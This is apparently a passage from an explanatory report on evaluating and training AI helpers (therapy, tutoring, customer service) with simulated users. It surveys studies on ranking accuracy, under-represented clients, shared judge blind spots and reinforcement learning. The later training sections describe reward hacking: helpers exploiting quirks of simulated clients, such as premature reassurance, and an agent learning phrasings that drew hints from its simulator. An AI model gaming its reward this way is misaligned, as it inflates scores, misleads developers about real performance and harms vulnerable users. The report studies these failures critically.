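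Some of the simulated users had only the task and basic background. Others also had a profile of the real person, which included details such as message length and how the person responded to corrections. Dou and colleagues compared the ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

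Those figures describe 27 groups of conversations, because the researchers divided each assistant's results by difficulty or type of document. One score per assistant is closer to what a developer needs when choosing between them. Scored that way, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for tutoring, depending on the simulator, and between 0.17 and 0.47 for writing.

This is probably because people saw clear differences between the tutors but not between most of the writing assistants. The tutors' average ratings ran from 5.6 to 8.4. Seven of the nine writing assistants scored between 8.45 and 8.82, and only two small models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family scored lower. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. A second group of people might well have put the top seven in another order, so the simulators'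 failure to reproduce that order is weak evidence against them. The simulations did distinguish a bad assistant from the rest. In a later run with 18 assistants, Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57 in conversations with simulated writers, and every other assistant scored between 8.82 and 9.10.

Simulated users didn't have to be realistic to rank the tutors. The highest correlation, 0.97, came from simulated users without profiles, whose messages were nearly six times as long as people's, perhaps because a bad tutor's faults are obvious whoever is asking. Not needing profiles is convenient for developers, since Dou and colleagues extracted each one from the conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, which isn't possible before release. Specially trained simulators matched people's ratings of the SimulatorArena conversations more closely than prompted simulators did, according to *Training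 User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026).

People's ratings of the tutors did not always match how often they reached the right answer. They gave Phi-3 Medium an average rating of 5.67, close to the lowest, but reached the right answer in 79% of their 33 conversations with it, the highest share for any tutor.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated rankings of four versions of a chatbot, on topics that included emotional wellbeing. 530 people from 52 countries talked to the four versions without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then did the same in the role of each participant. The overall scores from the human and simulated rankings correlated at 0.98, and the order of the four was the same. When GPT-4o instead ranked the versions after reading the participants' own conversations, the correlation was 0.99, but the top two, which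 people had rated almost equally, changed places.

The simulated participants were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. They picked the real person's favourite 32% of the time after having their own conversations and 40% of the time after reading that person's conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A developer could therefore use such a simulation to find the version most people prefer, but not to choose one for a particular client.

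Systems of similar quality are hard to rank elsewhere too. The search simulator *AutoSim* put about 83% of pairs among twelve search systems in the same order as an official assessment. For the six systems closest in quality, it got 10 of the 15 pairs right with 2023 data and 14 with 2024 data.

At the extreme, a simulator can rank conditions well but get their levels far wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with people who had seen the start of an AI's answer and had to decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The published human results cover 15 conditions, combining five subject areas with three levels of how confidently the AI's answer was worded. Qwen 72B ordered the conditions much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates were off by an average of 30.9 points.

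Even that ranking was less impressive than it looks. People relied on confidently worded answers more than 80% of the time and on hesitant ones less than 15%, so a rule based only on the wording would have reached a correlation of 0.94. The differences between subjects were much smaller, and Qwen 72B misjudged them by 19.6 points on average, whereas assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points.

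### Finding the failures that people will meet

Testing on simulated clients can also lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was responsible for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24% of those with people. Customers were responsible for 40% of the failures in the simulated conversations and 62% in the human ones, often because they misunderstood or followed only part of the instructions.

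A developer who saw only the failures with simulated clients would focus on making the agent carry out requests correctly. That would help, but it would leave most of the failures with real people unfixed. The developer might still be able to fix many of those by having the agent ask confused customers what they meant, just as a medical agent can ask when a headache started.

The best evidence that simulated clients can reveal the right failures comes from Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on up to 160,000 sessions with Ash's users to write the user's messages. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell simulated sessions from real ones. In each simulated session, they found the two messages that made it most recognizable as simulated, generated eight alternatives for each, and trained the simulator to prefer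 the most convincing. They did this three times, with a new discriminator each time.

The researchers ran the simulator with 14 versions of the chatbot, and GPT-5 checked both the simulated and the real sessions for a long list of possible faults. Versions that failed more often in simulation also tended to fail more often with real users, with a correlation of 0.83. The mix of faults was also similar in simulated and real sessions. Simulators that relied on a prompt alone did not produce the negative and resistant behaviour that exposes some of these faults.

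This setting is closer to the developer's problem than shopping or maths, since the users were real people seeking support. But with only 14 versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. The same judge model, GPT-5, also scored both sets of sessions, so any fault it fails to detect would be missing from both sets of scores and wouldn't lower the agreement. Like other fine-tuning, the method requires records of the people to be simulated, so a developer without them can't use it.

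### When a ranking survives wrong levels

Whether a wrong level spoils the ranking depends on whether the simulator is equally wrong about each helper. Let R be a helper's success rate with real clients and S its rate with simulated ones, and let b be the simulator's bias for that helper, S − R. For two helpers A and B,

$$S_A-S_B=(R_A-R_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

Suppose helper A succeeds with 70% of real clients and helper B with 50%. If simulated clients are easier to help, and both rates rise by 20 points, the test will show 90% and 70%. Both rates are too high, but the difference between them is still correct, so A still comes first.

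Now suppose A succeeds because it asks good questions, while B waits for clients to volunteer information. Simulated clients who volunteer everything will raise B's success rate much more than A's. If A rises to 75% and B to 80%, B will look better in the simulation even though A is better with real people.

In the medical test by Deng and colleagues, replacing a private simulated patient with a forthcoming one raised GPT-6 Sol's score by almost 10 points more than MiniMax M3's. If real patients are more like the private one, a test with only forthcoming patients would bias the comparison toward GPT-6 Sol by that amount. This could reverse the ranking if the true gap between the models were 5 points, but not if it were 30.

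A simulator's bias is likely to be most uniform when the helpers work in similar ways. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, tested simulated users on nine chatbots that recommend things such as films. A simulator based on a language model was more reliable than an older, rule-based one, but still did not reliably reproduce people's ranking of such a varied set. The 14 chatbots in the Slingshot AI study probably had more in common. Comparing two versions of one helper should therefore be more reliable than comparing a helper that mostly listens with one that sets exercises, as long as neither version has been tuned against the simulator.

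Rankings also fail when simulated clients are so easy to satisfy that every helper scores near the maximum. The real difference between two helpers then doesn't show in their scores, and which one ranks first depends on chance.

Developers who already have results with real clients for a few earlier helpers can check how much b varies by running those helpers with the simulated clients and calculating b for each. If b lies between 15 and 20 points for all of them, a simulated lead of 12 points probably reflects a real one. If b ranges from 0 to 20, differences in b could easily produce the same lead. Developers have to repeat the check for each group of clients, because the bias can differ between groups, as it did between speakers of the two dialects.

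## Which clients and harms do simulations leave out?

A developer can correct for a kind of client who turns up too rarely in a simulation, but not for one who never turns up. Let p_k be the share of real clients who are of kind k, and f_k the helper's failure rate with them. The overall failure rate with real clients, F, then has two parts:

$$F=\sum_{k\ \text{simulated}}p_k f_k\;+\;p_{\text{missing}}\,f_{\text{missing}}$$

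If the simulator portrays a kind of client well but too rarely, the developer can still measure the failure rate for that kind, f_k, and weight it by the kind's true share of clients. If the simulator never produces a kind of client, the developer can't measure the failure rate, f_missing, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose 300 independent simulated conversations produce no failures, which puts the failure rate for the simulated kinds of client below about 1%. If 5% of real clients are of a kind the simulator can't produce, the overall failure rate could still be almost 6%. Most of the failures would fall on that 5% of clients, a burden that *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also warns about.

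### People missing from both sets of records

A helper is most likely to fail with people whose sessions are missing from its training data. These people are often scarce in other text too, for the same reason. They may rarely see a therapist or write about themselves, or their clinics may not be allowed to share records. The simulator is also a language model trained on human text, so it has little information about them when a developer asks it to play one. It will tend to give them the behaviour of better-recorded people, whom the helper has already been trained to treat. The helper then passes the test, but the developer learns least about how it would treat the people it is most likely to fail.

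Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence that a helper is good when the simulated clients would rarely expose a bad one. Suppose a developer thinks a helper is equally likely to be good or bad with teenagers, and a good one always passes. A pass lowers the chance that the helper is bad from 50% to 9% if the simulated teenagers would expose a bad one 90% of the time, but only to 44% if they would expose it 20% of the time.

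Some evidence suggests that simulators portray groups less accurately when there is less recorded data about them. *SAGE* (2025), which describes a user simulator, cites earlier findings that language models reproduce majority groups' behaviour more faithfully and can turn personas with minority traits into stereotypes. The dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found also fits this pattern.

An AI and its simulated patients can have the same gap if both are built from the same database. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. Its prediction models and the simulated patients' medical profiles both came from the health records of All of Us, a large American research programme. People aged 13 to 19 made up 0.1% of the patients'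 age distribution. A random set of 60 profiles, the number in the study, would include at least one teenager only about 6% of the time. The AI may never be offered to teenagers, but the test would be just as likely to miss any other group equally rare in the records.

### The typical patient crowds out the others

Simulations can also leave out people who are well covered in the simulator's training data. Two people with equally severe depression may have different symptoms, and *The Average Patient* (2026) examines whether simulated patients differ in the same way. The researchers had seventeen models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, using one-line personas that specified only severity. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The researchers then compared each model's answers with those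 of real people who had the same total score.

Real people with total scores from 15 to 24 answered "not at all" 10% to 15% of the time, while simulated patients with the same totals did so at most 4.5% of the time. The simulated patients had nearly every symptom at a middling level. On questionnaires that include less typical symptoms, however, they tended not to report those. For example, 21% of simulated patients reported fainting, compared with 76% of real people with the same totals.

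The study explains this with a limit on how much simulated patients can differ:

$$H(\text{answers})\;\le\;I(\text{persona};\text{answers})\;+\;\sum_k H(\text{answer}_k\mid\text{persona})$$

H is variety measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit, and I is how much of the persona's information reaches the answers. Simulated patients can differ only because their personas differ or because the model gives different answers for the same persona. A persona that names one of four severities contributes at most two bits. Variation within a single persona adds the equivalent of at most 6 to 97 different sets of answers, depending on the model. The same calculation for real people with the same totals gives 1,300 to 12,500 sets.

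People who are pretending don't seem to have this fault. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students filled in a trauma questionnaire after being told that an injury would earn them a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. Models playing injured students did so at most 0.37 times as often. The human sample is small, but the result suggests that an actor might portray an atypical patient better than a model does.

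A lack of variety among simulated patients can make a test useless for some purposes. The researchers had an AI interview simulated patients and record their symptoms. Patients who had been given only a severity level had almost all of the first eight symptoms, so an interviewer that reported every symptom for everyone would have looked just as accurate as the AI. Patients based on a real person's answers lacked 18.8% of those symptoms. For these patients, the AI correctly recorded whether they had a symptom 96% to 98% of the time, compared with about 81% for an interviewer that reported every symptom.

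### Records the helper has not seen

The argument that simulations leave people out assumes that the simulator has no better source of information than the helper has. A clinician who has treated teenagers with panic attacks can write a persona using knowledge that no transcript in the training data contains. Real data can also help. In *The Average Patient*, giving the model a real person's symptoms to express restored half to two thirds of the natural variation. Larger models, explicit reasoning and published personas all left simulated patients less varied than real people.

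*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 516 published case reports of psychotherapy, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 patient profiles. For each profile, a model maps how the patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another in a network. For example, anxiety might stop a patient from talking about her problems, which isolates her and makes her more anxious. To train the simulator, the researchers had another model reconstruct this network from simulated conversations, and rewarded conversations that made the reconstruction more accurate. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the resulting patients and rated them, on average, as more authentic than patients from earlier simulators.

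Case reports are a promising source because journals tend to publish unusual patients. But the simulator first learned how patients talk from 423 conversations in which one language model played the patient and another the therapist, so the case reports added new facts about patients without replacing the model-written speech it had learned from.

Another option is to simulate clients with a base model, which has had no assistant training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that base models stay closer to human behaviour. Using one could bring back behaviour that assistant training suppresses, such as rudeness. It can't add people who are missing from the training text, because the base model and the assistant learned from the same text.

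### Clients who resist

Clients often resist their counsellors, but public collections of therapy transcripts contain few examples of this. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortage to ethical constraints and privacy editing, which tend to remove difficult exchanges. If an AI helper and a simulated client both learn from these collections, both will have few examples of resistance to learn from. Assistant training adds to the problem by making models agreeable.

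To fill the gap, Liu and colleagues started with 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to find moments when the counsellor had touched on something the client was sensitive about. The model then rewrote the client's reply, and up to three later turns, to show resistance such as defensiveness or avoidance. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the rewritten sessions, and then trained it further on counsellors' ratings of its replies and its reasoning about the client's motives.

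Simulated clients built with the *Patient-Ψ* method cooperated in 87.9% of their reactions to a counsellor, compared with 60.8% for the new clients, called ResistClient. Counsellors also rated ResistClient as more realistic, at 2.39 out of 3 against 1.87. But the study gives no cooperation rate for real clients in the same situation, so we can't tell whether 60.8% is about right or too low. ResistClient learned to resist from replies written by a language model. Counsellors checked the labels on these replies, which would catch an implausible refusal but not the absence of a kind of refusal that the model never wrote.

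A developer can also overcorrect by making simulated clients too uncooperative. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), physicians preferred simulated patients who described their symptoms vaguely, but said that real patients are rarely completely uncooperative, so a helper that failed only with clients who refused everything might still do well in a clinic.

### Patients with impaired memory or attention

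Some patients can't follow the conversation properly, and a fluent language model has trouble imitating that. In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated patient an impairment in memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social cognition. After a ten-turn conversation, judges named up to two impairments they thought they had seen. When GPT-5 played the patient from a prompt, human judges named the right one in 58% to 70% of conversations, depending on the prompting method and whether the therapist was a person or a model. They also named a wrong one in 36% to 48%.

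The researchers' alternative, StsPatient, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. They first had a language model write pairs of instructions and replies, one for an impaired patient and one for a healthy patient. They recorded the simulator's internal activity on each and averaged the differences to get a direction, v, for each impairment. Then they added this direction at random moments:

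$$h_t'=h_t+z_t\,\alpha v,\qquad P(z_t=1)=s$$

Here h_t is the model's internal activity at one layer as it produces the word or word fragment t, and α is the strength of the push. The severity s is the probability of applying the push at any given moment. At 0.2, the push is applied about one time in five, which produces occasional lapses, and at 0.8 it is applied most of the time.

With this method, the small model Qwen3-8B did better than GPT-5. Human judges named the right impairment in 82% to 84% of conversations and a wrong one in 28% to 32%. Ratings of authenticity improved much less, to about 3.95 out of 5, compared with at most 3.91 for GPT-5.

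The missing-people argument also applies to this method. The directions come from text a language model wrote when asked to imagine memory loss, because suitable records of real patients are scarce. The judges were volunteers from the research group and its academic colleagues, who had received some background training. Such judges can easily recognize a textbook impairment, but a patient who displays one may still be a caricature. When the researchers pushed the model towards impaired social cognition and asked what a diamond symbol stood for, it swore and refused to answer. Each simulated patient also has only one impairment, whereas real patients often have several. Text also leaves out the pauses and slow speech that a clinician would notice.

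### Vague and frightened patients

People describing an illness to a chatbot may be frightened or embarrassed, or may not know which details matter. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls the medical facts and the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

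The researchers tested four language models with five patient personas and 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded for urgency. The way a patient communicated could significantly change how urgent a model judged the case to be, an effect that a test with only articulate patients would not have shown.

Real conversations are probably the best available remedy for this omission, but they come only from people who chose to type their symptoms into a chatbot. They too leave out people who distrust chatbots or can't write well enough to use one.

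Shawon and colleagues tried to represent part of that group by instructing simulated patients to write with limited, functional or proficient health literacy. A patient with limited literacy might mention "my morning pill for my nerves", which the AI has to match to a standard medical term. Its first choice was correct for 47.6% of facts from patients with limited literacy, 69.6% from those with functional literacy and 81.9% from those with proficient literacy. This gap is a useful warning to the AI's developers, but the real one could be larger or smaller, since the researchers have not yet compared the simulated patients with real ones. The simulated patients with limited literacy used simple words but averaged 34 words per reply, compared with 29 for those with functional literacy, and real people who struggle to explain themselves may well write less.

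Strong emotion is also hard to produce by prompting. In the example dialogues of *EmoPatient* (2026), a palliative care simulator, a prompted patient stayed fairly composed after hearing a poor prognosis, even when the prompt included emotions. When a separate component directed the patient's emotions, the patient showed shock and broke down.

### What happens outside the conversation

Even a simulation that portrayed a client perfectly would leave out what happens after she closes the app. Suppose the helper suggests that the sixteen-year-old with panic attacks ride the bus for one stop, and she agrees. At the bus stop she drinks first to calm herself and learns that she can ride a bus if she is drunk. The transcript shows sound advice and a willing client. A developer can have a language model write a diary of her week, as Steenstra and colleagues do, but the drinking will appear in it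 only if the model generates it.

Many real users quit partway through a conversation. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict when. They took 735 real conversations in which users had given up after eight turns, showed them to models one turn at a time, and asked after each turn whether the user would stop there. GPT-5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. Choosing one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5% of the time, although the models didn't know how long the conversations were. In more than two thirds of the conversations, GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would continue past the turn where they actually left.

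Jeong and colleagues also tried pushing a smaller model's internal activity towards the user's role, much as StsPatient does for impairments. The model predicted more departures, but it picked the right turn at most 5.9% of the time. Making simulated clients quit more often is therefore easier than making them quit for the reasons real people do.

Simulated clients who never leave early inflate a helper's results. Suppose a helper needs 12 turns to get a client to a workable plan, and succeeds with 80% of simulated clients, all of whom stay. If 5% of the remaining real clients left at each turn, 54% would still be there after the twelfth. Even if the helper did equally well with those who stayed, its success rate among all real clients would be 43%.

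Dependence is harder still to simulate. A person who depends on a helper may return every night or stop calling her friends. In a simulation, the developer's program usually starts each conversation, so the developer sets the number of visits. The simulated client has no friends to neglect unless a model generates them. Long simulations can still expose harmful replies, and Li and colleagues report safety failures in prolonged conversations between AI systems and simulated vulnerable users. But these simulations can't measure how many real users would come to depend on such a system.

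Some harm takes weeks to appear even in a clinic. As Shawon and colleagues point out, it usually takes six to twelve weeks to judge whether an antidepressant works, so a patient could take the wrong one for that long before anyone noticed. In their records, a drug counts as successful if the patient stayed on it for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another antidepressant. But a patient may stay on an ineffective drug because nobody reviews the prescription, and a simulation based on these records could also count that drug as successful.

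Benefits can be slow as well, and a test that stops after one session would miss any that come later.

### Why simulated improvement is a prediction

A clinician can judge the AI helper's replies in a simulated session because the helper actually wrote them. Any recovery the client shows is the simulator's prediction, since no person's mood changed.

More runs make the average of these predictions more precise without making it more accurate. Let Δ̂ be the average improvement over all simulated runs, Δ_model the average the simulator would give after endless runs, and Δ_people the average improvement among real clients:

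$$\hat{\Delta}-\Delta_{\text{people}}=(\hat{\Delta}-\Delta_{\text{model}})+(\Delta_{\text{model}}-\Delta_{\text{people}})$$

More runs shrink the first difference on the right but don't change the second, which can be measured only with data from real people.

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a helper that explicitly predicts how a user will respond. It keeps an estimate of the user's hidden state, such as how ready the user is to act. In one example, a user mentions having taken a new medication for two weeks. The user could be anxious about side effects, pleased with the progress or thinking of stopping. For each possible kind of reply, the helper predicts how the user's state would change and what the user would say next. It then chooses the kind of reply that it predicts will reduce its uncertainty and lead to a preferred response.

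A real user's next message can correct these predictions, although Luo and colleagues note that the system never has direct access to the true state. With a simulated user, the next message is another model's prediction, so nothing in the exchange measures a real person.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about therapy, so they may predict fairly well how a typical adult with mild depression would respond to a familiar technique. They have the least information about people who are missing from that text.

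### When helper, client and judge share a model

A mistaken belief about patients does the most damage when the helper, the simulated client and the judge all share it. Suppose one model plays all three roles and associates suicidal thoughts with open despair. As the client, it shows despair whenever it plays someone suicidal. As the helper, it asks about suicide when the client shows despair, and as the judge, it approves of this. The helper might then fail to ask about suicide when a real client jokes about dying, and the test would not have revealed the problem.

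Shawon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both the simulated patients and the AI they tested. They removed the simulator's internal notes before passing on each reply, so the AI couldn't see the answers. But they acknowledge that two systems from one family could still share blind spots, and recommend repeating part of the test with a different model. They judged the conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, from another company, but that protects only the scoring from shared blind spots.

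Adding a second judge helps only if its errors are different. If each of two judges misses a share m of the failures, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harms. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of harms get past both. That rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 9% at 0.9, so a second judge that closely resembles the first catches very little that the first missed.

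Human judges and models make different mistakes, but both can miss the same subtle errors. Shawon and colleagues replaced some of the simulated patients' medical facts with similar but wrong ones, such as mild depression instead of moderate. They then asked human annotators and the judge model whether each patient had expressed the original facts accurately. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.73 over all facts but 0.30 on the altered ones. Agreement between the humans and the model was 0.78 over all facts and 0.24 on the altered ones.

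Using models from different companies is a sensible precaution, but they have learned from much the same text. The 17 models in *The Average Patient* came from eight developers, and all produced patients less varied than real people.

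## What happens when a helper is trained against simulated clients?

A developer who has built simulated clients to test an AI therapist can also use them to train it, by reinforcing the replies that lead to high scores. The AI can then make its own mistakes and see their consequences, which it can't do with old transcripts. But errors in the simulator are more serious in training than in testing, because they can change how the AI behaves as well as make its test results misleading.

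### Conversation, score, update

Recent studies mostly use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose the helper is practising on the simulated sixteen-year-old with panic attacks. The program runs several conversations from the same starting point, and because the helper chooses its words partly at random, they go differently. In one it asks what happens on the bus, and in another it recommends breathing exercises straight away. A judge model or a program gives each conversation a score, r, and compares it with the average for the group of G conversations:

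$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}r_g$$

If four conversations score 8, 5, 5 and 2, the average is 5 and the values of A are 3, 0, 0 and −3. The update makes every reply the helper gave in the first conversation more likely and every reply in the last one less likely. It doesn't change the simulated client. The program then repeats the cycle with other clients, often for hundreds of rounds.

This procedure uses no therapist's words. It treats a reply as good if the conversations containing it scored well. The helper trains on conversations it produced itself, including its mistakes, so self-induced shift is much less of a problem than in imitation. But the training is no longer myopic, because a question at turn two can now earn credit for what the client says at turn nine.

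Rewarding whole conversations is also crude, because it reinforces a clumsy question in an otherwise excellent conversation along with everything else. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for customer-service agents by penalizing individual turns that set the task back. It can identify those turns because each task has a database with a known correct final state, which therapy lacks.

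### How the simulator's errors add up

Wang and colleagues, who showed how a helper's departures from a therapist add up over a conversation, prove a matching result for a simulated client's departures from a real one. Their Theorem 3.2 states that, for any fixed helper,

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}\right|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

J_real is the helper's expected total score over H turns with real clients, and J_sim is the same for simulated clients. R_max is again the largest score for a single turn. The simulator's error at turn i, δ_i, is the average gap between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next client message, summed over all possible messages.

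The proof follows the same steps as the one for imitation, except that the helper now stays the same and only the clients' answers can make the conversations diverge. Early errors again matter more than late ones.

Suppose δ is 0.02 at every turn. Over ten turns the sum is 0.02 × 55, or 1.1, so the simulated score could be off by 11% of the maximum. Training involves two versions of the helper, one from before and one from after, and each has its own error. Writing B for the bound on each version's error, we get

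$$J_{\text{real}}^{\text{after}}-J_{\text{real}}^{\text{before}}\;\ge\;\bigl(J_{\text{sim}}^{\text{after}}-J_{\text{sim}}^{\text{before}}\bigr)-B_{\text{before}}-B_{\text{after}}$$

If both bounds are 11%, the theorem guarantees a real improvement only when the simulated improvement is more than 22% of the maximum score.

Nobody could rely on such a guarantee in practice. Two messages with the same meaning count as different if their wording differs, so δ for free conversation would be far above 0.02, and the bound would probably be too loose to rule anything out. The theorem also assumes that real and simulated conversations start with the same mix of clients and are scored by the same rule. The theorem is more useful for what its definition of δ implies about training.

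### Training can seek out the simulator's mistakes

The error δ_i is an average over the conversations a helper has. A different helper has different conversations, so its δ_i can be much larger even with the same simulator. Training changes the helper, so an error measured before training may not apply to the trained helper.

Suppose a simulated client behaves like a real one except when the helper reassures her before hearing her out. The simulated client then says she feels much better and the conversation scores 9 out of 10, whereas a real client would go quiet and the conversation would score 5. All other conversations score 7 with either client. At first the helper reassures too early in 2% of conversations. Training with the simulated client reinforces early reassurance because it scores above average, until the helper does it in 80% of conversations.

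| | Early reassurance | Average score, simulated clients | Average score, real clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 7.04 | 6.96 |
| After training | 80% | 8.60 | 5.40 |

Anyone who checked the simulator before training would have found it almost perfect, with an error of 0.08 points. After training, the error is 3.2 points, and the helper has become worse even though its score rose. This is simulator exploitation, in which a helper scores higher, without anyone intending it to, by using quirks of the simulated client that real people lack.

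The example also shows why a simulator's errors matter more in training than in testing. In a test, a simulator that overrates some kinds of reply and underrates others may still get the average score about right. Training reinforces the overrated replies and drops the underrated ones, so the errors no longer cancel out.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the damage a bad simulator can do. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to help users edit a document and, separately, to tutor them in maths. In one version, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the users, with the finished document or the correct solution in its prompt. The researchers report that simulators prompted this way tend to accept flawed work or give the answer away. In a second version, they first fine-tuned the simulator on conversations in which a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, had played the user.

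| Training | Editing score | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| With the prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The editing score measures how closely the wording of the final document matches the target. The editor scored worse after practising with the prompted simulator than with no training, and its output grew by more than half. Practising with the same simulator improved the maths results, probably because maths depends less on the user. An editor has to find out what the user wants, so it does worse if the simulator it trained with revealed this too easily, while a model can often solve a maths problem with little help from the student.

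The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen3-235B also played the users in the final test. Fine-tuning therefore made the practice users resemble the test users. The result fits the theorem, but no people took part, so the experiment can't show that the fine-tuned simulator would prepare a helper for real users.

The maths result for tutors has a further weakness: the reward depended on whether the tutor's final answer was correct, so a tutor could earn the full reward by telling the student the answer. Rewarding the student's success would be closer to the aim of tutoring, but it would require simulated students who fail as real ones do. Practising on students who take hints as readily as the chess simulators in *StudentSim* would do little to teach a tutor which hints are good.

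### An agent that learned one customer too well

In most experiments it is hard to tell whether a helper has exploited the simulated client or the judge. Zeng and colleagues largely avoid this problem by having a program score their agent on whether the database ends up in the right state, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the score.

Two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters were trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The training runs differed only in the customer's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0.1 the customer was highly predictable, and at 1.0 it varied more.

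The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards during training, and sooner, than the agent trained with the more varied customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the first agent's score on retail tasks rose until about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score never fell. The second agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

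Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. They inferred this from the scores, and GPT-4.1 is also a simulator rather than a person. Still, an agent that had simply become better at the task should not have scored lower with a new customer.

A developer who tests a helper only with the simulator it trained on would miss such a decline. The main result for *LOGIGEN* has this weakness, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers in both training and testing. The larger of the two final agents completed 79.5% of the tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, compared with 40.7% for the untrained model. Much of the gain may carry over to other customers, because the final agent had practised at the higher temperature, but a test with a second simulator would be better evidence.

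Therapy simulators may be especially easy to exploit in this way. *The Average Patient* found that simulated patients with the same diagnosis are much more alike than real ones, so a trick that works on one will probably work on many. Raising the temperature varies the wording, but it can't add kinds of client the model never produces.

### What 283 people preferred

The most direct way to judge a training simulator is to train a helper with it and let people try the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) did this with general-purpose assistants, all trained from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B.

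The researchers built two main simulators from the same larger model, which had 14 billion parameters. The role-player had only a prompt, with a goal and instructions to act like a human user, keep its requests vague at first and make occasional mistakes. The fine-tuned simulator was trained to predict users' messages in about 269,000 real ChatGPT conversations, much as UserLM was. Each assistant practised in conversations of up to five exchanges. Two judge models, which were given the user's goal, then scored the quality of the assistant's replies.

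The researchers recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
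| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People noticed no improvement in the assistant trained with the role-player, even though its score in conversations with that role-player had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. They noticed a modest improvement in the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, choosing it about seven times in twelve. People who preferred this assistant often described it as personal and natural, and many found that the other trained assistant was stiff and used too many bullet points.

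The two simulators also differed in their opening messages. Conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with a real user's message, whereas the role-player wrote its own. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant with a role-player that used real openings. They did not ask people to try it, but they tested it on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real chats that judge models mark against checklists. The assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. The win rate rose to 59.9% with real openings and to 61.3% when randomly chosen personas were added, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Real openings could therefore explain about a third of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage, but personas added little and more than half of the gap remained.

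On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had its largest lead over the one trained with the plain role-player in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items. The two did not clearly differ in maths and coding. In the editing and tutoring experiment, the simulator also mattered most for the task that depended on the user's wishes. Therapy is more like writing than maths, since there is seldom one right answer and a good reply depends on what the client has said. The choice of simulator therefore probably matters a lot for an AI therapist, although nobody has repeated the comparison with therapy clients or with a much larger assistant.

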